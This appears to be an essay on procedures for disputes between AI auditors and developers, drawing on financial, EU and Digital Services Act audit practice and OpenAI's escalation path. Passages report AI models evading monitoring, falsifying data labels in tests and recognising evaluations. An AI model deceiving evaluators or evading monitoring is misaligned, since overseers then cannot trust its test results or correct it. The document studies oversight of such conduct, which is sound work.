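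The European Union cut the reply period for special reports from two and a half months in 2012 to six weeks by the time of the 2018 regulation. A revised version replaced that regulation in 2024, according to the European Commission. Pausing the deadline for member states remains a weak point, because they have replied late before. The European Commission (2007) complained that about half of their replies to the auditors' preliminary findings for 2005 came too late to use in its own reply.

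The Court's rules also do little to stop auditors from softening their findings. If the Court deletes a passage after hearing from the institution, the matching part of the reply is removed too, which makes sense because there is nothing left to answer. But the note of changes goes to the Court's members, and the regulation requires publication only of the replies and the timeline. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the auditors dropped a false allegation or gave up a true one under pressure. The American duty to state significant changes and the reasons for them is better on this point.

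### Agreed facts in the United Kingdom

The UK's National Audit Office clears the facts in its reports with the department concerned before it publishes, but keeps control of its conclusions. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee questions officials about the reports, and clearing the facts first helps keep officials from spending the hearings disputing the figures.

AI auditors should be wary of adopting clearance's aim of agreement. Clearance works partly because senior officials expect to answer to the committee in public, and AI developers face no such hearing after an audit. If an auditor can't publish a fact until the developer agrees to it, the developer can keep that fact out of the report by withholding agreement. Auditors would be safer seeking agreement for a set time and then reporting whatever remains in dispute.

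### Rules for a single reply

Delay is easy to measure, but measuring how much the findings were softened requires both the draft and the reason for each change. A good procedure therefore has to limit delay and keep a record that would show any softening.

Limiting the developer to one reply prevents repeated rounds of dispute. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) builds this limit into the design of a system in which one company's AI agent audits scientific work done by another company's agent. A disputed finding returns to the auditor once, and the auditor either withdraws it and logs the reason, or upholds it. If the auditor upholds it and the two agents have used up their rounds (three by default), the dispute goes to a person. Dong and Chen argue that without a limit, two agents could go on correcting each other indefinitely, with every round looking plausible.

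Under Dong and Chen's protocol, the agent under audit cannot lodge a dispute. The person in charge of the project has to supply the grounds, so that the agent doesn't persuade the auditor to drop a finding. Anyone who objects to the rule behind a finding must propose an amendment, which takes effect only between audit cycles. This restriction on amendments would also suit audits of AI developers, since a company could otherwise answer a finding by rewriting the safety policy it had broken. Dong and Chen support the protocol only with argument. An audit took a median of six minutes in their deployment, but a round between two organisations can take weeks, which strengthens the case for limiting rounds.

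In a human audit, one round means that the developer replies once, and the auditor then revises the finding or answers the objection in the report without circulating the new draft for further comment. The developer should get a second reply only if the auditor adds a new criticism or makes an old one harsher. The developer should then have a few days to answer what is new, and nothing else.

The developer should also have a fixed period to reply. Six weeks would be far too long for most AI audits, since Transluce's whole pilot at OpenAI was to last six weeks. GAO's shortest period, seven days, is about right for a finding that bears on an imminent release, and its 30-day period would suit a finding about how the board oversees risk. A week is fair only if the auditor has already checked the basic facts with the developer's engineers, as GAO does at its exit conference. The developer should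 get an extension only if it names specific evidence that could change the finding, and the rest of the report should go ahead in the meantime.

GAO's experience suggests that a right to publish without the developer's comments does little if the auditor hesitates to use it, so the contract should make the auditor's next step automatic once the reply period ends. Requests to remove confidential information need a separate deadline, because a developer could otherwise use them to delay the report. At the Department of Defense, reviews for sensitive and classified information took longer than the comments did.

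The developer should reply in writing, attach its evidence, and have one authorised person sign the reply. Otherwise, a developer with several teams can send objections one at a time, some of them contradictory. The auditor can inspect sensitive evidence on the developer's premises. It should change a finding only when the evidence supports the change. If the developer offers an explanation without evidence, the explanation should appear in its printed reply, and the finding should stay as it is.

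A log should record each change the auditor makes to the draft findings after the developer replies, with the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the evidence. It should also cover calls and meetings, because a developer that wants to apply pressure is unlikely to do so in its formal reply. The full log can go to everyone entitled to the full report, while the public version lists the significant changes.

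The report should include any findings the two sides still dispute, with the developer's objection beside each finding and the auditor's answer after it. Printing an objection doesn't by itself call for a qualified opinion, since the auditor may have all the evidence it needs and disagree with the developer.

### A failure rate of 12%

Suppose an auditor sends a model 500 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the safeguard lets 60 through. In the draft finding, the auditor reports a failure rate of 12% and concludes that the safeguard breaches the developer's own limit of 5%. The developer replies that the figure came from a misconfigured test and raises several other objections.

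| The developer's objection | What it supplies | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The safety filter was off for 200 of the requests, which produced 42 of the 60 failures | Logs that match the auditor's own settings file | Change the finding |
| Ten of the other failures gave an attacker no real help | Its opinion of the ten answers | Reread them, and print the objection if it still disagrees |
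| The company's own tests found a failure rate of 1% | No data | Print it, marked as unverified |
| A newer version fixes the problem | A release note | Print it, and keep the finding for the version tested |
| Real users rarely send such requests | Usage figures | Print it, because it doesn't affect how often the safeguard fails |

The first objection is right, so the auditor drops the 200 faulty tests. That leaves 18 failures in 300 requests, or 6%. The developer may prefer to count 18 failures in all 500 requests, which gives 3.6% and puts the safeguard within the limit. But that would count the 200 dropped requests as successes, though nobody tested the complete safeguard on them and some might have got through with the filter on.

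The auditor has to change the conclusion as well as the number. If the 300 remaining requests are a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 9%, so the auditor can no longer say firmly that the safeguard breaches the 5% limit. Rerunning the 200 requests with the filter on would narrow that range, and the developer should make the same version available for the rerun before the reply period ends. If the developer doesn't, the auditor should publish the 6% figure with its range and say why there was no rerun.

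The log would record the change from 12% to 6%, the weaker conclusion and the evidence for both. It should also record who configured the test. If the developer's own staff left the filter off, readers should know that this led to the auditor's mistake.

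## Publishing a report while a disagreement stands

An auditor can print a developer's objection beside a finding, but if the developer has refused to hand over a log or a model version, the auditor may have no finding to publish. Financial auditors regularly face such gaps and publish without waiting for anyone to rule on whether the refusal was justified. They state in the report what they couldn't check and weaken their conclusion to match.

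An auditor can publish the report on its due date without anyone else's agreement, even while a disagreement stands. Even if a disputed log was out of scope, readers need to know that the auditor never saw it. How well this method works depends on the consequences for a company whose report discloses a gap in the evidence. Those consequences are substantial for a company listed in the United States, but so far minimal for an AI developer.

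### Four kinds of opinion

Auditors of company accounts give one of four opinions. An unqualified opinion means the auditor concluded that the accounts give a fair picture in every important respect. A qualified opinion means the same, but with an exception, such as the value of the stock in one warehouse. An adverse opinion means the auditor concluded that the accounts do not give a fair picture, and a disclaimer of opinion means the auditor could not reach a conclusion.

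If there is a significant problem, the choice depends on whether the auditor knows the figures are wrong or can't tell, and on how much of the accounts the problem could affect.

| | The problem is confined to one part | It could run through the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor knows the figures are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

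International auditing standards set out what an auditor should do when a company's managers withhold evidence partway through an audit. The auditor asks them to lift the restriction, raises the matter with the directors, and tries to get the same facts another way, such as by writing to customers instead of reading the company's ledger. If that fails and the missing evidence could affect only a limited part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. If it could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns if the law and the state of the work allow, and otherwise reports that it cannot give an opinion.

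US standards are stricter when the company causes the gap in the evidence. When a client imposes a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. The auditor is missing the same evidence whether a flood destroyed the records or a finance director locked them away, but the finance director may have done so to hide a problem.

France has a useful test for the line between a qualification and a refusal to certify. As French Business Law sets out the rule, auditors who lacked evidence must refuse if they cannot clearly mark out its effect on the accounts, or if no wording of the exception would let a reader make an informed judgement. An AI auditor could use the same test. Take the claim that a developer's models have not tried to evade monitoring in the past year of internal use:

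| What the auditor got | Opinion on the claim |
|---|---|
| Complete logs, with no attempts in them | Unqualified |
| Complete logs except those of one named research project | Qualified, naming the project |
| Logs that show an attempt, whether or not they are complete | Adverse |
| A sample of logs that the developer picked | Disclaimer |

An auditor can give an adverse opinion without complete logs, because one attempt is enough to disprove a claim that no attempts were made. An auditor who has found one should not disclaim an opinion instead, even though both sides would be more comfortable with that. US standards forbid financial auditors to disclaim an opinion when they already know that the accounts are materially wrong.

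Under the same standards, an auditor that disclaims an opinion should not list the tests it carried out, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer. AI auditors do report their tests in this situation. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra model over three days and found that it falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra's output mentioned that the model might be under evaluation. Because of these remarks and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment "either way".

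That is effectively a disclaimer of opinion, and it was a good decision. But 0.17% is easier to quote than the reason for ignoring it. Omitting the figure would deprive other researchers of useful data, so it is better to put the disclaimer first and have the contract forbid the developer from quoting the figure without it. An auditor should also report the two causes of the Astra result separately, because the developer could have allowed more than three days but could not simply have ordered the model to stop suspecting a test.

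### What a refusal costs a listed company

A US listed company has to file audited accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every year. The SEC's staff does not accept accounts if the auditor has qualified its opinion because of a limit on the scope of the audit. The staff reasons that such an auditor has not done all the work that professional standards require to support an opinion. It rejects accounts with a disclaimer of opinion for the same reason. The SEC can relax its requirements for particular companies or transactions, but a company cannot count on this.

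In effect the company has not filed proper accounts. It can lose the right to use the short form that lets established companies sell new securities quickly, its lenders may be entitled to call in loans, and the stock exchange can start the process of removing its shares. A finance director who refuses to open a warehouse therefore risks more than an awkward paragraph in the auditor's report, so most arguments about access end before the report is due, without anyone having to decide who was right.

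The SEC also rejects accounts that the auditor considers wrong, and this matters as much as the rule about scope. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a set of records would lead to an adverse opinion, which would cost it $90 million. Opening the records then costs it $30 million on average. The company is better off refusing if a disclaimer costs only $5 million, but better off opening the records if a disclaimer also costs $90 million. Stating a scope limitation draws out evidence only when the limitation costs the company about as much as an adverse opinion would.

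Readers could penalize a company for withholding information by assuming the worst about what is missing. Companies with clean records would then disclose them to avoid suspicion, and only those with something to hide would still refuse. This works less well when companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. AI developers have several, so readers can't tell whether a developer that keeps something secret is being careful or hiding a problem.

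### Changing the auditor

A company that dislikes its auditor's opinion can look for a milder auditor. US rules allow this but make the company explain itself. When an auditor resigns or a listed company dismisses it, the company must report the change under Item 4.01 of the SEC's Form 8-K within four business days. Item 304 of Regulation S-K specifies what goes into the report:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the change
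- whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports contained an adverse opinion, a disclaimer or a qualification
- any disagreement in the last two financial years, or since, over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the company had not satisfied it
- whether the company has let the old auditor answer the new one's questions freely.

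The third item covers disagreements that the two sides later resolved, but not initial differences that arose from incomplete facts and disappeared once the auditor had the rest. This boundary is sensible and would suit AI audits too.

The company must give the former auditor a copy of its account no later than the day it files it, and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees. The company must file that letter within two business days of receiving it, and no later than ten business days after the original report. Both accounts of the disagreement are therefore supposed to be public within three weeks, without a hearing. Item 304 also addresses opinion shopping. The company must disclose if it consulted its new auditor, before hiring it, about a disputed accounting question or the opinion it might give, and the advice was a factor in the company's decision on that question.

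It is uncertain whether any of this deters companies from shopping for a milder auditor. Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that US companies were more likely to change auditors after a qualified opinion, but found no sign that those that changed got cleaner opinions afterwards. The second finding is only limited reassurance, because a company in trouble usually remains in trouble and may get another bad opinion even from a milder auditor.

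Lennox (2000) dealt with this problem in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* by estimating the opinion each British company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to switch auditors. Companies would have received unfavourable reports more often under the opposite choice, which suggests that they shopped successfully, sometimes by keeping a lenient auditor. Britain had no Form 8-K, though departing auditors had to make a statement about any circumstances that shareholders or creditors should know of. In *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, Newton and colleagues (2016) found that US companies subject to the disclosure rules also succeeded in shopping for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly where audit firms competed hard for clients.

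None of these studies compares companies subject to the rule with similar companies that aren't, so the rule may prevent some shopping. It clearly doesn't prevent all of it, partly because it applies only when the auditor leaves. If the threat of dismissal makes an auditor give in, the company keeps its auditor and has nothing to file.

The SEC requires public companies such as Meta and Google's parent to report a change of financial auditor within four business days, but the rule does not cover the people who audit their AI models. An audit contract could borrow from this rule by giving a departing auditor the right to publish a short letter about unresolved disagreements. That right would have to outlast the contract, because the auditor would need it after leaving.

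### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest comparison from the technology industry. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply with the Act. As in AI audits, the audited company picks and pays the auditor, and much of the evidence sits in its own computer systems, but the Act makes the audit compulsory and the report public.

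The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A comment may recommend improvements or criticise the benchmarks that the platform set for itself, but it cannot be a finding that the platform broke the rule. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The audit contract must set an end date and a procedure for resolving disputes between the platform and the auditor. According to the recitals, which explain the rules, the platform should grant access "without undue delay" and annex the contract to the audit report.

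EU law already requires the dispute clause that AI audits lack. The EU meant outsiders to be able to read the clause, but it lets the parties decide the content. In BDO's (2025) report on the social network X, the appendix for the written agreement takes up one of 86 pages, which leaves little room for a procedure.

None of the three conclusions allowed under the Digital Services Act fits an auditor that cannot tell whether a platform complied, though the Act requires auditors to explain why they could not examine something or express an opinion. In these cases, auditors have used the disclaimer of opinion from financial audit. In the first round of reports, published in late 2024, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers on their duties to assess and reduce risks to society. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces these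 to an industry group of audit firms, which had advised its members in many cases not to reach a conclusion on any duty that the Commission was already investigating. Platforms' refusal to provide evidence was not the main reason for the disclaimers.

The group's stated reason was that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them, and cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who argues that the disclaimers have a doubtful legal basis. The stated reason would justify a disclaimer in any audit, since a regulator might always know something the auditor doesn't. An auditor can instead give an opinion and state that it rests on the evidence available to it. In these cases the disclaimers put no pressure on the platforms and let everyone avoid an awkward conclusion about the duties most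 in doubt.

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that meets dozens of duties but fails one gets a negative overall audit opinion. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 platforms audited in the first year got a negative overall opinion, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* identifies the exception as Wikipedia. In the second year, 19 platforms got negative opinions, Snapchat got a positive one with comments, and only the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive one. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) puts negative opinions at 11% in the first year and 6% in the second. The two sets of figures are consistent if KPMG counted opinions on each duty separately.

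Readers learn almost nothing from an overall grade that nearly every platform fails, and a failing grade does a platform little harm when its competitors have failed too. The grades for separate duties are more informative. Only X received any negative conclusion on the central duties to assess and reduce risks, so the other 17 failing platforms must have failed on other duties. Albert found that most auditors only checked whether the paperwork on the central duties was in order, since the law gave them no settled benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms had defined their own compliance benchmarks. An AI auditor that judges a developer by the developer's own safety policy would be in much the same position.

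### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry group's advice and reached conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. Missing evidence led it to different results on two duties. It gave no conclusion on the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, because it could not verify that X had kept them or had ever produced them. It gave a negative conclusion on the duty to consider particular sources of risk, partly because X said that a separate assessment of risks from its use of data existed but did not provide it.

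The difference is defensible. If a company says it carried out a legally required assessment but cannot show it to the auditor, the most natural explanation is that no adequate assessment exists. Missing files are weaker evidence that somebody deleted them. An AI auditor could make the same distinction between a safety test the developer cites but won't show and a log it may never have kept.

A platform that receives an audit opinion that is not positive has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it declines a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. The audit report and the platform's report both become public. X declined FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

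For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Albert reads X's switch as an attempt to hit "the reset button". He infers this motive from the sequence of events. Some other EU audit regimes require periodic changes of auditor, so a change alone is not suspicious. But the industry group's advice was public, so X could have predicted what BDO would do.

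X met the formal requirements of the disclosure rules by publishing the unfavorable report, its refusal, and then a report with fewer conclusions. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching its transparency duties, but had not yet decided the case about risks. Disclosure let outsiders like Albert compare the two audits and see what had happened, but it did not make X act on FTI's findings.

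### Meta-transparency

AI auditors have begun to negotiate the right to describe the limits of their work. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of their pilot. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them.

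Transluce will report what access it requested from OpenAI, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how the answers affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one motive for keeping quiet, though the two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027.

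A list of the auditor's requests and the developer's answers is better than a general paragraph about limitations, because readers can see which refusal weakened which conclusion. It also discourages the auditor from complaining about documents it never requested, since readers can see that it didn't ask. However, the list can't include refusals of things the auditor didn't know existed, so a developer can avoid a recorded refusal by not mentioning a monitoring system.

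Neither auditor has promised a fixed form of conclusion. An investor can see at once that a financial auditor has disclaimed, because the word has one meaning and must appear in the opinion. A reader of an AI report has to work out from several pages of caveats whether the auditor reached a conclusion with an exception or no conclusion. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting on outside audits varies widely between developers and even within one company, and they cite analyses that found its quality declining. Developers often mention outside evaluators only in general terms in their system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. A developer whose auditor wrote "we could not assess this" can therefore write "outside experts assessed our model" without saying anything false.

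Using the four opinions would make that harder and take almost no extra work. The auditor would publish one of the four for each claim and list any missing evidence beside it. A claim that received a disclaimer would not count as audited, and the contract could include that rule.

### How developers respond to published findings

Most of the evidence suggests that public embarrassment will not regulate AI developers as the SEC regulates listed companies. Supporters of meta-transparency could argue that it will, and they have some evidence. Apollo's complaint about its access at OpenAI quickly drew a public answer from the company's head of research, though an answer does not itself give an auditor access.

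The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined how companies and policymakers visibly responded to outside evaluators' findings. Its researchers gathered 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk.

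For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no public response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company took a particular measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers documented some use of the finding in policy for 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

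The 86% includes any findings that developers fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so it is not the share that companies ignored. Developers have good reasons to keep quiet about a security flaw. The true rate of repair must be at least as high as the visible one and may be much higher. The study also covered findings, not refused requests. A refusal may be easier to reverse than a fault is to repair, since the developer only has to give the auditor access to a folder.

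Even so, the study weakens the case for meta-transparency. A finding that a model is dangerous gives a company more reason to act publicly than a note that an auditor didn't see certain logs. If companies visibly answer one serious finding in seven, the note alone probably won't make them act. And if a company fixes a problem quietly, outsiders can't tell, because they rely on the public record. The Belfer researchers conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, verification and follow-up, like those in medicine or finance, could make companies respond more consistently. Apollo Research seems to agree. It wrote in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

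### Who would act on a qualified report

No one is required to reject an AI developer's product because its auditor disclaimed an opinion. The White House accord calls for the companies to bring in an auditor but doesn't call for any particular opinion, so a report full of disclaimers would satisfy it as well as a favorable report would. A developer that expects a set of logs to lead to unfavorable findings therefore faces roughly the choice in the example above, and a disclaimer would have almost no consequences for it.

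A large customer could change that without waiting for a law. A bank that buys access to a model could require an unqualified opinion on the safeguards it relies on, or a lower price and a right to leave if the auditor disclaims. An insurer could charge more when evidence is missing or exclude the risk from the policy. Both would need to read the opinion on each claim, because the European audits show that an overall grade reveals little. They would also need to know why evidence was missing. A developer can't readily fix a model that detects signs of testing, but it could reverse a refusal to provide evidence the same day, so penalising both equally would be unfair.

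Buyers can put only limited pressure on developers, because they care most about faults that would hurt them, such as a leak of their data, and much less about whether an unreleased model has tried to evade monitoring inside the developer's offices. For risks that fall mainly on the public, a regulator or the developer's own rules would have to attach consequences to a disclaimer. A developer could, for instance, write into its safety policy that it will treat any claim that carries a disclaimer as unproven when deciding whether to release a model. It could still withhold the logs, but it could no longer rely on the claim they were supposed to support.

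## Escalation to executives, boards and oversight committees

When someone at the developer refuses to show the auditor logs, escalation takes the disagreement to that person's boss and, if necessary, to the people above, in an order that the two sides fixed in advance. The person who refused may be an engineer guarding an unfinished project or a lawyer who reads the contract narrowly, and either one's boss can overrule the refusal. A disclaimer can warn readers that the auditor never saw the logs, but it would usually be better for the auditor to see them.

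The contract has to specify who may start an escalation, who decides at each step, how long each decision-maker has, what each can order, and what the auditor may do if all of them refuse. An executive with no deadline can refuse by not answering, and a director who sides with the auditor can only ask the executives to reconsider unless the contract lets directors order access. The auditor also needs some recourse outside the company, such as a right to publish the refusal, because otherwise the last decision-maker can suppress the dispute.

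### The path at OpenAI

OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments, published in November, include a section on "Oversight and dispute resolution". Transluce described the steps for its own pilot. A disagreement about access, redactions or other conditions goes first to Transluce's contact person at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. If that is insufficient, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

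The direct route is the best part of this arrangement. If a complaint could reach the committee only through the executives, they would choose when to pass it on and how to describe it. Auditors had asked for such a route two months earlier in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It called for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and for protection against retaliation when auditors reach unflattering conclusions. Some signatories work for Transluce or METR and would benefit from both measures. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no obvious stake in audit contracts.

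However, Transluce's wording leaves some doubt about when it can use the direct route. "If that is insufficient" could mean that the executives have refused, or only that they have taken too long. Transluce gives no deadline for any step, so there is no agreed point at which a delay counts as a refusal.

This could matter a great deal in a six-week pilot, particularly since the six weeks start in early December and include Christmas and New Year. If the contact person turned down a request on 14 December and the executives replied on 8 January, Transluce would have about a week left, and the committee would still have to meet.

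OpenAI's other assessors have published less about disputes. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes for Apollo and METR cover scope and publication but include no escalation path. METR's terms do prevent some disputes, because METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run and the agreed access, and doesn't need OpenAI's permission to follow each new lead. Goodfire needs an escalation path less, because it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and is closer to a consultant than to an auditor.

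The Forum's letter cites posts supporting embedding from outside OpenAI, by the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and by Elon Musk. None of their companies appears to have published an escalation path. OpenAI's is limited, but outsiders can at least see who is on it.

### The audit committee of a listed company

After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which moved control of the auditor from managers to the audit committee, a group of directors. In a US listed company, this committee hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. It is also directly responsible for resolving disagreements between managers and the auditor about financial reporting. Its members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers and experts, and the company must pay for them.

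A finance director therefore can't dismiss the auditor over a dispute, and the committee doesn't have to rely on the finance director's lawyers to understand the dispute. Managers can't hide it from the committee either, because US auditing standards require the auditor to report significant disagreements with management, even resolved ones. The auditor must also report serious difficulties in doing the work, such as long delays by managers, unavailable staff and unwillingness to provide information. An auditor of AI developers could use almost the same list.

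The committee can tell managers to correct the accounts or open the records, but it can't make the auditor sign an opinion the auditor thinks is wrong. It can replace the auditor, but the company must then disclose the change publicly on Form 8-K. This division of powers would suit AI audits. A higher decision-maker can require the company to give access without dictating the auditor's findings, which answers a question that Brundage and colleagues left open.

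Having an audit committee guarantees little by itself. A former dean of Stanford's business school chaired Enron's, but Senate investigators concluded in 2002 that financial ties between Enron and some of its directors had compromised the board's independence.

### One business day to tell the regulator

Section 10A, which Congress added to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, adds an escalation path for illegal acts that ends outside the company. An auditor that finds a likely illegal act must tell management and make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. Starting with management makes sense because managers can fix the problem fastest and may have an innocent explanation.

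If management does not correct the problem and the board does not make it do so, the auditor must decide whether that failure justifies resigning or issuing a non-standard audit opinion. If it does, and the act materially affects the accounts, the auditor must report formally to the board. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy by then, it must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

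The last step works because the board gains nothing by staying silent. If it does, the auditor's report goes to the regulator. The law also bars private lawsuits against the auditor over the report's contents, which gives the auditor one less reason to hold back.

Auditors have rarely sent the SEC such reports, possibly because boards fix problems when they see the deadline coming, or because auditors avoid reaching the formal conclusion that would trigger it. In the earlier steps, the auditor must act only "as soon as practicable", so a case can stay with management for weeks.

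| | Section 10A | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The auditor, which has a legal duty to do so | Transluce, if it chooses |
| Who hears it | Management, then the board, then the SEC | The contact person, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee |
| Deadlines | "As soon as practicable", then one business day for each of the last steps | None stated |
| What they can order | The board can order managers to act, and the SEC can investigate and penalise | OpenAI can grant access; no express power for the committee to order it |
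| Exit | The auditor reports to the SEC itself | Transluce reports which requests OpenAI declined |

An AI developer could copy the one-day step by contract, without any new law, even though refusing to show an auditor a log is usually legal. The contract could require the executives to send an unresolved request to the committee within one business day, and let the auditor send it if they don't.

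### Why OpenAI might prefer its own directors

OpenAI has good reasons to send disputes to its directors instead of to an outsider. Directors already owe the company confidentiality, so they could read a disputed log the same afternoon, including parts that contain trade secrets or legal advice. An outside neutral might first need weeks of vetting. OpenAI Foundation says the committee covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company, so executives can't reply that a project is outside its authority. Directors also know about release dates and other plans that make a dispute urgent, and they can change the internal policy that caused the refusal.

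OpenAI's board showed that it can act quickly when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 with almost no warning. Altman was back within a week, after investors objected and most of the staff threatened to leave, so a board's decision may not last if the rest of the company resists it. An order to open one set of logs to auditors would provoke far less resistance. The greater risk is that a routine complaint never gets the directors' attention.

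### Is the committee independent?

Transluce calls the Safety and Security Committee independent, which is partly true. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by campaigners critical of the company, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

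The committee is therefore more independent than two directors in 11 suggests, because both of them are on it. But every other member is also a director of the company whose executives refused the auditor. According to the page, some directors also hold personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. A ban on consulting fees like the one for audit committees wouldn't cover those stakes.

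OpenAI's restructuring agreements offer some protection. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, says they require the company to consider only its mission when it makes decisions about safety and security. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. So a director who sits on both boards should not oppose an auditor's request merely because granting it would delay a profitable product. But outsiders can't check a director's motives, and executives could claim that a refusal is about trade secrets and that the rule therefore doesn't apply. OpenAI could rule out that claim by declaring that every dispute over an auditor's access is a matter of safety and security.

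It could also let Kolter and Christiano decide these disputes alone. They would still need a rule for conflicts of interest, because Christiano once worked at OpenAI, and METR began as a team at the research centre he founded. In a dispute with METR, OpenAI's executives could fairly ask Christiano to step aside.

### Can the committee compel access?

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The committee could use this power to settle an audit dispute indirectly, by telling executives that a model will not be released until the auditor has seen the logs. This would usually work, since delaying a major release by a week would harm the company far more than letting an auditor read logs for an afternoon.

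The committee's power to delay a release does not help when there is no release to delay. Much of the current work at OpenAI concerns training runs and models that only its own staff use. In those cases, the committee would have to rely on its power to require measures that reduce risk, which Not For Private Gain also describes. Whether showing a log to an outsider counts as such a measure is debatable. Transluce's terms leave decisions on access to "OpenAI" without stating whether the committee can overrule the executives. One sentence in the contract could give the committee that power.

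The executives have their own reasons to refuse an auditor's request for evidence. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. A request that could delay a release may therefore reach executives who are deciding whether to approve that release. They should get a short time to fix an honest mistake by their staff.

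The committee has its own interest in supporting the auditor. In 2024 OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations, so it learns about the models largely from the people it oversees. Transluce will be a separate source and will give the committee a full set of findings. If the executives decide what Transluce can examine, they also limit what the committee can learn from it.

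### A path that fits a six-week audit

The committee's members are part-time directors, and OpenAI began its embedded assessments with four organisations. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Not For Private Gain had already questioned in November 2025 whether a handful of part-time directors was enough. The contact person should therefore resolve most requests, and the committee needs to hear only disputes over evidence that could change one of the auditor's conclusions.

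For those disputes, the contact person could have one working day, a named executive two, and the committee's chair three. If anyone misses a deadline, the dispute should move up without a new request from the auditor. Because a full committee is hard to convene in three days, the chair should be able to decide alone and then tell the other members. The chair could order access, order it with conditions such as reading the log in a secure room, or refuse in writing with reasons. If the chair refuses or doesn't answer, the auditor would record the gap and could publish it.

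That takes at most six working days, or a fifth of a six-week audit, which is still a lot of time to lose over one log. A committee chair who can't spare an hour within three days is a poor choice for the last person on the escalation path, though a developer might call that demand an unreasonable burden. OpenAI could name a deputy for the chair.

A deadline on the last step of escalation would also help developers. Apollo Research's recourse when a negotiation fails is its right to publicise the limits of its work. With a deadline, both sides would have known in December whether the negotiation had failed. OpenAI would have had a stronger complaint if Apollo had gone public before then, but none if Apollo had waited until the deadline passed.

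### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor can escalate only problems it knows about, and it often learns of them from the developer's staff. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and at least one of them linked the decision to conversations with an auditor.

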